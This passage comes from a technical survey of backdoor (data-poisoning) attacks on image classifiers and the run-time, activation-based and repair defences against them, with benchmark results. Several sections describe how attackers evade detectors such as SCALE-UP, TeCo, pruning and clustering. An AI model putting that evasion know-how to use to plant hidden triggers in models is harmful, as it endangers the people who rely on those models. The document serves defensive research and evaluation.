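*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests each input by multiplying all its pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and capping the results at full brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel value of 0.15 becomes 0.45, then 0.75, then 1. The score is the share of brightened copies that the model gives the same label as the original image, so four out of five gives 0.8. A score above the threshold counts as a sign of a trigger.

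The defender needs only the predicted labels. With about 100 clean images per class, the defender can correct for classes whose images keep their predicted labels unusually often. Running all the copies through the model together makes each prediction take only about 5% longer.

Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered image keeps the target label when brightened, but only for a simplified model and as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers normally poison far fewer, so the evidence for SCALE-UP is mainly experimental. On CIFAR-10, the version that uses no clean images had an AUROC of 0.971 for BadNets, 0.918 for WaNet and 0.945 for ISSBA. STRIP scored 0.989, 0.475 and 0.498 on the same attacks. SCALE-UP's lowest score was 0.816, on a clean-label attack that uses adversarial noise as its trigger.

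An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can add brightened triggered images with their true labels to the training data. This lowered the AUROC for a BadNets model to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. It also made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise significantly reduced its success rate. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that SCALE-UP also failed to separate that attack's triggered images from clean ones, but the test used only 20 images.

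IBD-PSC, a detector from 2024, amplifies network parameters instead of pixels and checks whether the prediction stays confident. This avoids the cap on pixel brightness, but the defender needs access to the weights.

The TeCo test by Liu and colleagues measures how unevenly an image's label holds up under different kinds of damage. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, at five levels of severity, and records the lowest level at which each corruption changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these levels. With five corruptions instead of 15, a clean image might give 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3, a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered image might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 2, a standard deviation of 2.2, because some corruptions destroy the trigger at low severity and others leave it working.

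So TeCo does not assume that the trigger survives everything, only that it survives some kinds of damage much better than others. Like SCALE-UP, it needs only labels. Liu and colleagues compared it with STRIP and with a frequency detector, which never queries the model and looks only for unnatural fine patterns in the image. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | STRIP | Frequency detector | TeCo |
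|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.790 | 0.989 | 0.911 |
| Input-Aware | 0.283 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| WaNet | 0.395 | 0.566 | 0.915 |
| LIRA | 0.555 | 0.912 | 0.953 |
| ISSBA | 0.364 | 0.896 | 0.868 |

The perfect score in the second row shows that a trigger that is hard to reuse can still be easy to detect, even for a detector that uses no information about the model. The same detector misses most of WaNet's warps.

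Scores for the same defence vary a good deal between research groups. Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.497 for the frequency detector against ISSBA on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.896 here. Small differences between scores from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

TeCo averaged 0.943 over all the attacks, datasets and networks. That figure doesn't depend on a threshold, but in practice a defender has to choose one. With a threshold of 1 for every model, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly. It also needs up to 75 extra predictions for each image.

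Liu and colleagues tried to train backdoors so that triggered images react to corruption in the same way as clean ones. For BadNets, this reduced TeCo's AUROC to 0.675 at the mildest setting, but the attack succeeded only 30% of the time. For ISSBA, TeCo's AUROC fell to 0.591, while the attack still succeeded on 91.7% of images and clean accuracy fell by only three points. On GTSRB and CIFAR-100, the same training left TeCo's AUROC at about 0.91, so the evasion is not yet reliable.

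Both groups evaluated their tests on attacks with one target class. The smoothing results suggest that all-to-all backdoors would be harder to detect, at least for SCALE-UP, which relies on the network's predictions staying constant. The tests' performance against arbitrary-target attacks is harder to predict, because the intended class doesn't depend on the true one, but the network still has to identify the attacker's chosen class from a possibly damaged trigger.

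### Repainting one region at a time

In September 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, returned to the idea of removing the trigger, but without Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's inner layers. Their method, TRIM, needs only predictions:

1. Divide the image into regions with a general segmentation model.
2. Ignore any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
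3. Repaint each remaining region separately and ask the model for a new prediction.
4. Mark the regions whose removal changes the label.
5. Repaint all the marked regions of the original image together, and classify the result.

TRIM also stores a description of each region it has checked. If a similar region appears in a later image, TRIM reuses the earlier result. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it had to repaint only about 10% of the regions.

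The main results come from a ResNet-50, with 10% of the training data poisoned:

| Dataset and trigger | Success without TRIM | Success with TRIM | Clean accuracy without TRIM | Clean accuracy with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one BadNets patch | 97.17% | 3.30% | 91.29% | 87.22% |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers | 91.56% | 3.45% | 89.73% | 84.13% |
| CIFAR-10, one trigger in scattered pieces | 88.21% | 2.03% | 86.45% | 84.56% |
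| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 98.12% | 16.34% | 90.56% | 86.03% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, VSSC (a semantic trigger) | 91.61% | 5.13% | 84.17% | 78.73% |

TRIM relies only on the label changing when the trigger disappears, not on the model giving constant answers, so it should work under different target rules. In an all-to-all test with a BadNets patch, it reduced the attack success rate from 89.15% to 3.41%, almost the same as for a single target.

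However, if an image contains two triggers that can each produce the same label alone, removing either one does not change the label, so TRIM marks neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a dominant trigger hides a weaker one. TRIM can look for the weaker one once it has stored the dominant trigger from another image. The low success rate in the two-trigger test suggests that the triggers there were seldom redundant in this way.

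The defence's speed depends on how it repaints a region. A diffusion model took nearly six seconds, which is far too slow for a car approaching a stop sign. A classical method took 0.02 seconds, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used it for the small CIFAR-10 images.

The Input-Aware attack was the hardest case in their tests. They explain that patterns specific to one image rarely match anything in the store and are harder to isolate as a region. The attack still succeeded 16.34% of the time, compared with between 21.60% and 47.30% under the three other defences they tested. If an attacker could submit four photographs, each with an independent 16.34% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 51%.

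## Defences that use internal activations

Most run-time tests need only a model's outputs, but a defender who has the weights can also record the activations of its inner layers. A backdoor may leave two kinds of trace there. Triggered images may form a separate group within their target class, because the network classifies them by the trigger rather than by the features it uses for clean images. They may also activate neurons that stay inactive on clean images, as in the *BadNets* traffic-sign detector. The early defences each rely on one of these traces, and several later attacks remove them.

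### Splitting each class in two

Suppose an attacker has stamped a patch on some pictures of a 5 and labelled them 6. After training, the network recognises a real 6 by its shape, but it classifies a patched 5 as a 6 because it detects the features of a 5 together with the patch. The output is the same, but the activations behind it should differ. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the training data:

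1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image.
2. Sort the images by label and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
3. Split each class into two groups with k-means, a method that assigns every image to the nearer of two group centres.
4. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The defender needs the training data but no images known to be clean. Step 4 is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. The most reliable check was to train a second network without one of the groups and classify the omitted images with it. The second network mostly puts clean images in their labelled class and poisoned images in their true class. Chen and colleagues divide the number of images put in the labelled class by the number put in the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for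 poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Comparing the sizes of the groups takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas classes with 15% poisoned images usually split 85 to 15.

On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean. The same procedure applied to raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. The attack used a fixed patch and the all-to-all rule, but detection still worked because the method examines each class separately. It also worked when 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class and poisoned with images of 4, 5 and 6. On traffic signs and film reviews, the method found every poisoned example with no false positives.

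The second network also reveals the true class of the poisoned images, so the defender can correct their labels and continue training. In an MNIST model, this reduced error rates on a mixture of clean and poisoned images from 31–35% to at most 1.6%. The continued training took 14 passes through the corrected images, compared with 80 passes through the full data for training from scratch.

In all these tests, poisoned images made up roughly 10% or more of the target class. Schneider and colleagues' attack on ImageNet needs only two poisoned images in a class of about 1,300, and k-means is unlikely to put so few images in their own group.

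### A score for each training image

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of splitting the class into groups. For each class, they average the latent representations R(x) of all its images and subtract this average, R̂, from each of them. They then find the direction v in which the results vary most, which is the top singular vector of the table of centred representations. The score is the squared distance from the average along this direction:

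τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

Here is an invented example with two activations per image and an average of (2, 0):

```
              R(x)       R(x) − R̂     score
clean        (0, 2)      (−2, 2)        4
clean        (0, −2)     (−2, −2)       4
clean        (1, 0)      (−1, 0)        1
clean        (−1, 0)     (−3, 0)        9
poisoned     (10, 0)     (8, 0)        64
```

The centred values vary most along the first activation, so v is (1, 0) and the second activation does not affect the score. The poisoned image gets by far the highest score. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as an attacker could plausibly have added, and retrains the network from scratch. The defender needs the training data and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, but again no clean set.

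Tran and colleagues also prove when the score works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be a limit on how much the clean images, and the poisoned ones, vary in any direction. If μ_D and μ_W are the averages of the clean and poisoned images, the condition

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

guarantees that the score separates nearly all of them. With 10% poisoned, the averages must be about 8σ apart. With two poisoned images in 1,300, the distance is about 62σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, but it shows why rare poisoned images are harder to find.

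Their main CIFAR-10 results cover eight attacks, each making the network mistake one class for another. With 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the target class, the attacks' success rates ranged from 74.2% to 99.8%. After removal and retraining, the rates were within one percentage point of those for a network trained only on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 poisoned images escaped removal, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of triggered images as the attacker wanted. The score did not work on raw pixels, where the trigger's signal was too weak. Researchers are still adapting the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process program code.

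*Marksman Backdoor* reports that the scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images overlapped on all its datasets. However, it describes computing the direction v from a small set of clean images, whereas the original method also includes the poisoned ones. This can change the scores a great deal. In the example above, the four clean images alone vary most along the second activation, so the poisoned image would score zero. Marksman's attacker also trains the model himself, so the victim would normally have no poisoned data to score. The test is some evidence that Marksman's triggered images do not stand out inside the network, but it does not test the original defence.

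### Removing idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a defence for a customer who receives a finished model. It requires only the model and some clean images. The defender runs the images through the network, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them disables the backdoor. When accuracy on clean images begins to fall, the defender stops removing neurons and fine-tunes the network by training it a little further on the clean images.

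Fine-tuning alone often fails, because it changes only the weights of neurons that respond to at least one training image. Neurons that react only to the trigger stay as they were. These are the attack success rates before and after each defence:

| Model and trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, background noise | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
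| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack on spoken digits used the all-to-all rule, so varying the target class did not protect a fixed trigger from pruning. The traffic-sign attack counted any wrong answer as a success, which partly explains why its success rate stayed higher.

### When recognition and trigger detection share neurons

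Pruning works only if the backdoor uses different neurons from the network's normal task. Liu and colleagues showed this by designing an attack against their own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then puts the idle ones back. A defender who prunes the network removes these idle neurons first. In the face recognition model, the backdoor kept working until pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23%.

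The same neuron can help recognise clean images and activate a backdoor because its output can take a range of values. For example, a neuron might output between 0 and 5 for round shapes and 20 for a trigger. If the next layer activates the backdoor only when that output exceeds 10, clean images never activate it. The neuron is active on clean images, so a defender who prunes idle neurons has no reason to remove it, and removing it would make round objects harder to recognise.

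Fine-tuning has more effect on such a backdoor because clean images activate the shared neurons, which allows training to change their weights. Fine-Pruning reduced this attack's success rate to 0% for faces and spoken digits and to 36.6% for traffic signs.

The Input-Aware attack's network has to match each trigger to the image underneath, so the backdoor is likely to share neurons with normal recognition even without special training against pruning. When Nguyen and Tran pruned their models, clean accuracy was never substantially higher than the attack's success rate on any of the three datasets, so pruning damaged normal recognition at least about as much as the backdoor. The all-to-all version also resisted pruning.

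Pruning did even worse against Marksman, whose success rate fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every level of pruning. Marksman's network has to work out which of up to 200 classes a faint pattern stands for, and may use many of its ordinary features to do so, although it need not match triggers to images. The published results for both attacks cover only pruning and do not include the fine-tuning step, which removed the backdoors with shared neurons in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

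Nguyen and Tran also tested mode connectivity, a repair method published by Zhao and colleagues in 2020. The defender takes two tampered models and looks for a continuous path of weight settings between them along which the loss on clean images stays low. A parameter t gives the position on the path, from 0 at the first model to 1 at the second. A model partway along the path, for example at t = 0.1, should still classify clean images well but no longer have the backdoor.

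For the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10, the error rates on clean and triggered images stayed close along the whole path. A triggered image counts as an error when the model does not assign it the attacker's class. The largest gap between the two rates was 20 percentage points, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 clean training images, so no model on the path had lost the backdoor but kept its normal accuracy.

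### Triggers that work on only one class

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures rely on poisoned images producing different activations from clean images of their target class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents TaCT, a source-specific attack that weakens this difference. TaCT adds triggered images from the source class to the training data with the target label, along with triggered images from some other classes that keep their true labels.

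In an ordinary all-to-one attack, the trigger alone is enough to make the network predict the target class, so triggered images have a strong common feature that clean images lack. Under TaCT, the trigger works only on images from the source class, so the network has to combine it with features it normally uses to recognise that class. The representations of triggered images therefore depend less on the trigger and more on ordinary content, and they mix with those of the target class.

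Tang and colleagues' defence, SCAn, still tests whether each class is one group or two, but takes into account how images normally vary. It treats each representation r as the centre of its class, μ, plus a variation that follows the same normal distribution in every class. The assumption is that a change such as dimmer light affects pictures of cats and trucks in similar ways. From a small set of clean images, SCAn estimates the covariance S of this variation, a table that records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. It then measures distance in units of the normal variation:

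d(r, μ) = (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ)

For each class in the suspect data, SCAn fits one centre and then two. If the second centre reduces the total distance between images and their centres by an unusual amount compared with other classes, the class probably contains poisoned images. SCAn measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose images normally vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, and the poisoned images lie 5 units from the clean ones in the second direction. K-means would probably split the class along the first direction, where the spread is larger. In SCAn, the gap between clean and poisoned images counts as five times the normal variation.

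SCAn can detect triggered images that lie close to their target class if they differ from it in an unusual direction. Its comparison between classes could be a weakness if many classes are targets, since an infected class would no longer be unusual.

### Attacks that aim to remove the separation

Other attackers have tried to remove these differences. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Blend, which needs access only to the training data. The poisoned images contain only parts of a blended pattern, and some of them keep their correct labels. As in TaCT, these correct labels prevent the network from relying on the pattern alone to predict the target class. To make up for the weaker link between pattern and class, the attacker uses a stronger version of the trigger after training. A 2020 attack requires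 control of the training and trains the classifier against a second network, which is trained to distinguish clean from triggered representations.

Some attacks bring triggered images closer to the target class without any such measures. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, measured this in the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 models. They calculated how similar other images were to clean images of the target class, using only the features that class normally uses. A similarity of 1 would mean that the activations have the same proportions.

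| Attack | Images of other classes, no trigger | Images of other classes, with trigger | Clean images of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Input-Aware | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

A BadNets patch makes the network assign an image to the target class without making the image's activations resemble that class. WaNet's warp is barely visible to people, but it changes the similarity just as little. The Input-Aware trigger, which varies from image to image, closes about two thirds of the gap between the activations of poisoned images and those of the target class. Whether the two stay separate therefore depends on the attack, and knowing that a trigger is invisible or varies between images is not enough to predict it.

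### Searching for the largest margin

MM-BD, a detector from 2024, needs neither poisoned nor clean images, only the trained model. Like trigger inversion, it runs a search for every class, but it makes no assumption about the trigger's form. For each class t, it looks for any input z, however meaningless, that maximises the margin

g_t(z) − max g_k(z), taken over all other classes k

where g is the network's raw score for a class. If the scores are 12 for "ship", 7 for "truck" and less for all other classes, the margin for "ship" is 5. Networks tend to overfit to triggers, so the largest possible margin should be higher for the target class than for the others. MM-BD reports a backdoor if one class is an outlier.

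The margin also includes the class's normal features, which can hide the trigger's contribution. For example, a linear classifier might have two features, the first a normal feature of the class and the second the trigger. If a clean class has weights (5, 0) and the target class has weights (3, 2), the highest possible score for an input of length 1 is the length of the weight vector. This is 5 for the clean class and √13, or about 3.6, for the target class, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search can't use the first feature, the highest scores are 0 and 2, and the target class looks more suspicious.

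Yang and colleagues apply this idea to deep networks and call it class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). With about ten clean images per class, they first learn a mask that selects the normal features of class t in the last convolutional layer. The search then minimises

−margin(z) + λ · C_t(z)

where C_t(z) is the average similarity between the activations for z and the masked activations for clean images of class t, with negative values counted as zero. A large λ discourages the search from using normal features. The same penalty can be added to *Neural Cleanse* and other inversion methods.

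To make detection difficult, Yang and colleagues poisoned just enough data for each attack to succeed about 90% of the time. They tested ten clean and ten attacked CIFAR-10 models for each attack, five times each, and counted a detection only if the method also named the right target class:

| CIFAR-10 model | Poisoning rate | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor, correctly cleared | 0 | 86% | 96% |
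| BadNets, all classes to one | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| WaNet, all classes to one | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| Input-Aware, all classes to one | 5% | 76% | 84% |
| Input-Aware, all classes to one | 10% | 88% | 96% |
| Input-Aware, one class to one | 3% | 10% | 48% |

Detection of the Input-Aware attack was much worse on other data. With CSO, it was 36% on GTSRB and 28% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. Against the ten coexisting triggers of Li and colleagues, all with the same target, CSO increased detection from 90% to 98%. Having several triggers with one target does not seriously hinder this method, because they all contribute to the same class's margin.

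Detection results were mixed for attacks that try to remove the separation. MM-BD with CSO detected Adaptive-Blend in 98% of trials, which shows that a trigger can still have an unusual effect on the output even if poisoned images mix with clean ones. MM-BD alone never detected the 2020 attack with the second network, and adding CSO raised detection to only 40%. Yang and colleagues also tried a trigger made from pieces of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target, so that the trigger would resemble the normal features that CSO suppresses. Detection stayed at 90% or more, even when the pieces were blended in strongly enough to be plainly visible.

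### The effect of correctly labelled triggers

Yang and colleagues also tested ML-BadNet ("mixed label" BadNet), which is harder to detect than ordinary BadNets. It uses the same combination of images as TaCT, although they present it as new. The trigger is a small fixed patch. The CIFAR-10 version is source-specific, so patched images from one source class get the label of one target class, while patched images from the other classes keep their true labels.

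In the following test, the attacker used 50 mislabelled images each time and varied the number of correctly labelled ones. The third column shows how often the patch also made the network classify images from other classes as the target, which the attacker does not want.

| Correctly labelled triggered images | Success on the source class | Misclassified images of other classes | Detection with CSO |
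|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.16% | 54.27% | 96% |
| 25 | 93.61% | 29.34% | 76% |
| 50 | 92.11% | 24.55% | 70% |
| 100 | 87.14% | 12.46% | 62% |
| 150 | 88.85% | 11.77% | 46% |

With no correctly labelled examples, the attack was not truly source-specific, since the patch also worked on more than half of the images from other classes. As the attack became more selective, detection fell by half, while the success rate on the source class fell by only about three percentage points. A defence tested only on source-specific attacks that lack such examples may therefore seem more effective than it is.

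Detection also depends on the network's architecture. On VGG-16, an older and larger convolutional network, MM-BD found none of the ML-BadNet backdoors, and CSO raised detection to only 36%. On a vision transformer, CSO raised detection from 0% to 20%. For ordinary BadNets on the same two networks, CSO reached 92% and 78%.

Yang and colleagues test only attacks with one target class, so their results do not show how CSO would handle Marksman. If every class is a target, there may be no outlier, a problem *Neural Cleanse* also has. In the linear example, however, a clean class's score drops to zero regardless of the other classes, so a defender might be able to judge each class separately. But a deep network's normal features are unlikely to disappear so completely.

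### Repairing models with several triggers

Unlearning can remove a detected backdoor, but the defender first has to reconstruct the trigger. Sun and colleagues argue that unlearning works better the more closely the reconstructed trigger resembles the original. In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) filter activations while the model is in use, which avoids both reconstruction and retraining.

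The defender must already have some images that carry the attacker's triggers, as well as a few clean ones. A defender might obtain triggered images after an attack, but not when inspecting a newly downloaded model. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a near-oracle assumption. The method has three steps:

1. Record the last convolutional layer's activations for the triggered images and subtract the average for clean images.
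2. Find the 18 directions in which these differences are strongest, again with singular vectors, and store them as the columns of a table V.
3. For every new input, replace the activations h with h − 0.78 · VVᵀh before the network makes its prediction.

The product VVᵀh is the part of h that lies in the 18 directions. If that part has a value of 10 in one direction, the filter reduces it to 2.2. The defender cannot filter many more directions without losing clean accuracy, because the network also uses them to classify clean images. On a ResNet with four triggers, filtering one direction left an attack success rate of 50.25%, and filtering 18 reduced it to 1.15%. Filtering 100 did not reduce it further, but clean accuracy fell from 94.04% to 57%.

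The main tests used CIFAR-10 and two to eight triggers that shared one target. The triggers included a patch, a single pixel, a blended pattern and a warp. Across six networks, attack success rates were between 94.2% and 99.8% before filtering and averaged 2.07% afterwards, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.24 percentage points. The comparison below gives the success rates after each defence. All the defenders had the same clean and triggered images, and the three unlearning methods come from Li and colleagues' work on multi-trigger attacks.

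| Defence | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 12.40% | 14.80% | 16.50% | 18.20% |
| Unlearning, then fine-tuning | 3.20% | 3.75% | 3.85% | 4.35% |
| Unlearning, then neuron pruning | 1.90% | 1.95% | 2.25% | 3.01% |
| Unlearning with anti-backdoor training | 2.25% | 2.87% | 2.00% | 2.55% |
| Subspace filtering | 1.33% | 1.82% | 1.61% | 2.58% |

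Filtering was better than the best unlearning method by less than one percentage point on every network except AlexNet, where it was slightly worse. Its practical advantage is that it needs no retraining and adds less than 0.07 milliseconds per prediction. The accuracy figures need some caution because Chatterjee and colleagues do not explain why, for the ResNet with four triggers and the same filter settings, clean accuracy is 94.04% on the validation images but 98.37% on the test images.

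A filter built from four types of trigger was also tested on four other types that the attacker had planted in the same model. The attack success rate was 2.14% for these, compared with 0.85% for the types used to build the filter. Triggers with a shared target apparently push activations in similar directions, so a filter built from some of them can help block the others. It would help much less against an arbitrary-target attack. Marksman's triggers for 200 classes have to produce 200 different outputs, probably through many more than 18 directions. A filter that covered them all could damage normal recognition as badly as the 100-direction filter did.

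## What published tests of attacks and defences show

Most of the success and detection rates reported so far come from the people who designed the attack or defence, who also chose the datasets, rival methods and settings. Researchers who ran many methods under the same conditions often got different results, and some well-known claims look weaker in their tests.

### What defence papers usually test

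Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, 181 of them from nine leading AI and security conferences. They included the other two, *STRIP* and *Fine-Pruning*, because so many later papers use them as baselines.

About 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10. According to the review's conclusion, 73% used only these two small datasets, which is a stronger claim. Only about 20% used the full 1,000-class ImageNet. A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of network (usually including a ResNet) and up to five attacks. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

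About 58% of the papers in the review considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and tries to get around it, although the review's introduction says that researchers almost never test one. A defence's designers also have little incentive to test it against a strong attacker.

Work on attacks has similar habits. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still tested their method for assigning all-to-all targets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

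### The same defences on larger datasets

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, with 16 defences, four network architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The five attacks were BadNets, a blended image, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, which uses adversarial noise. They did not test the Input-Aware attack or Marksman, so the results provide little evidence about triggers that cannot be reused or targets chosen after training.

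The table gives averages over attacks and architectures at a poisoning rate of 5%. NAD trains the suspect model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, I-BAU makes the suspect model unlearn adversarial noise, and Meta-Sift picks out a clean part of the training data.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack success | ImageNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
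| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| SCALE-UP | 78.0% | 61.2% | 87.1% | 19.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
| Meta-Sift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, but it ruined the CIFAR-100 models. NAD was one of the best on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, so the 50% attack success rate reported there means very little.

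These failures do not show that the backdoors resisted the defences, because NAD also reduced accuracy to 0.1% on clean ImageNet models, and I-BAU reduced it to 1.2%. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several of them. Tuning NAD for ImageNet might produce a usable model. But a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can't tune against the attack success rate, so the default settings are a reasonable test of what a user would get.

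When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times, the attack success rate varied widely from run to run under more than half of the defences. A difference of a few points between two defences in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Fixed, input-specific and all-to-all attacks under the same settings

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides shared code and a standard procedure for such comparisons. It reports tests of 12 attacks against 16 defences on four small-image datasets and four architectures, in 11,492 combinations. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares its own defence with older ones, using the benchmark's default settings. The table shows some of the resulting attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and a poisoning rate of 10%. ANP, in the second-to-last column, removes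 neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | NAD | *Neural Cleanse* | ANP | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.79% | 0.84% | 1.96% | 2.01% | 39.14% | 4.48% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 74.42% | 1.31% | 1.61% | 1.11% | 3.39% | 1.29% |
| Blended image | 99.76% | 10.17% | 47.64% | 99.76% | 47.14% | 26.82% |
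| Input-Aware | 98.35% | 1.62% | 0.92% | 0.70% | 1.57% | 0.02% |
| ISSBA | 97.07% | 20.27% | 70.77% | 97.07% | 75.22% | 2.89% |

The Input-Aware attack was among the easiest to remove, although its designers reported that it got past *Neural Cleanse* and pruning. The blended image, a fixed trigger from 2017, was much harder to remove. Wu and colleagues also found that defences did poorly against the blended image on all four of their datasets.

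The two sets of results for the Input-Aware attack are less contradictory than they look, because the tests differed. Nguyen and Tran tested whether *Neural Cleanse* would flag the model and whether pruning alone would remove the backdoor. In the benchmark, both *Neural Cleanse* and Fine-Pruning also fine-tune the network on clean images, which probably explains most of their effect on the backdoor. Where *Neural Cleanse* flagged nothing, as with the blended image and ISSBA, accuracy and attack success stayed the same to the second decimal place, so it apparently did not modify those models. It did change the Input-Aware model, so either the benchmark's version of the attack is easier to detect than the original or *Neural Cleanse* flagged the model for the wrong reason. Cross-trigger accuracy would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison does not include it.

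Fine-tuning may work so well here because the backdoor is fragile, meaning that small changes to the network's weights disrupt it. Wu and colleagues measured how sharply the loss on triggered images rises when the weights change slightly. The rise could be very steep for Input-Aware, ISSBA and WaNet, but was gentle for several fixed triggers. Fragility can't be the whole explanation, because ISSBA survived NAD and ANP fairly well, and BadNets, which is easy to remove, also had a steep rise.

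Abbasi and colleagues write that classical defences work on reusable patches but struggle with input-aware triggers. This fairly summarises the published detection results, but it does not fit these removal results, where the form of the trigger predicts little about how well a defence works.

Changing the target rule didn't protect the single-patch attack either. Every defence in the table reduced the success rate of its all-to-all version to less than 4%. However, some newer defences require information about the target rule. The basic version of *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) cannot identify an all-to-all attack by itself, so the defender has to specify that the attack is all-to-all or use a variant that works without a target class.

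### Existing defences against ten coexisting triggers

Li and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model and tested existing defences on it. Each trigger was on 1% of the training images, and the defender had 500 clean images. The table gives the average attack success rate after each removal method.

| Defence | One shared target | All-to-all | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.21% | 82.45% | 88.33% |
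| Fine-tuning | 79.85% | 70.31% | 86.28% |
| Fine-Pruning | 65.09% | 64.26% | 80.07% |
| NAD | 30.79% | 53.54% | 62.88% |
| ANP | 9.74% | 67.54% | 79.12% |

ANP did well when all the triggers had the same target, except against a pattern of faint stripes, which still succeeded 42.86% of the time. It did little under the other two rules. ABM, a fifth method, did best against the all-to-all attack, but the attack still succeeded about 49% of the time. When the triggers shared a target, Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP also lowered clean accuracy by between 8 and 11 percentage points.

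Li and colleagues also tested four detectors, including *Neural Cleanse* and MM-BD. Compared with the shared-target attack, the detectors' AUROC fell by nearly 50% under the all-to-all rule and by about 40% with random targets. None of them could identify the target classes in those two cases. The masks that *Neural Cleanse* found varied irregularly from class to class, with no outlier to indicate an attack.

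After Fine-Pruning, the all-to-all BadNets patch still succeeded on 52.38% of images in the ten-trigger model, compared with 1.31% for the single-trigger model in the table from Zhu and colleagues. The number of triggers may not explain the whole gap, because the patch was on 1% of the training images in the ten-trigger experiment and 10% in the other. The ten-trigger experiment also gave the defence only 500 clean images, whereas the benchmark normally provides 2,500, or 5% of the training set. Testing a single-trigger model with a 1% poisoning rate and 500 clean images would show how much the other nine triggers contribute.

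Combining defences may help. In preliminary tests by Li and colleagues, unlearning followed by a second method, such as fine-tuning or ANP, reduced attack success to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

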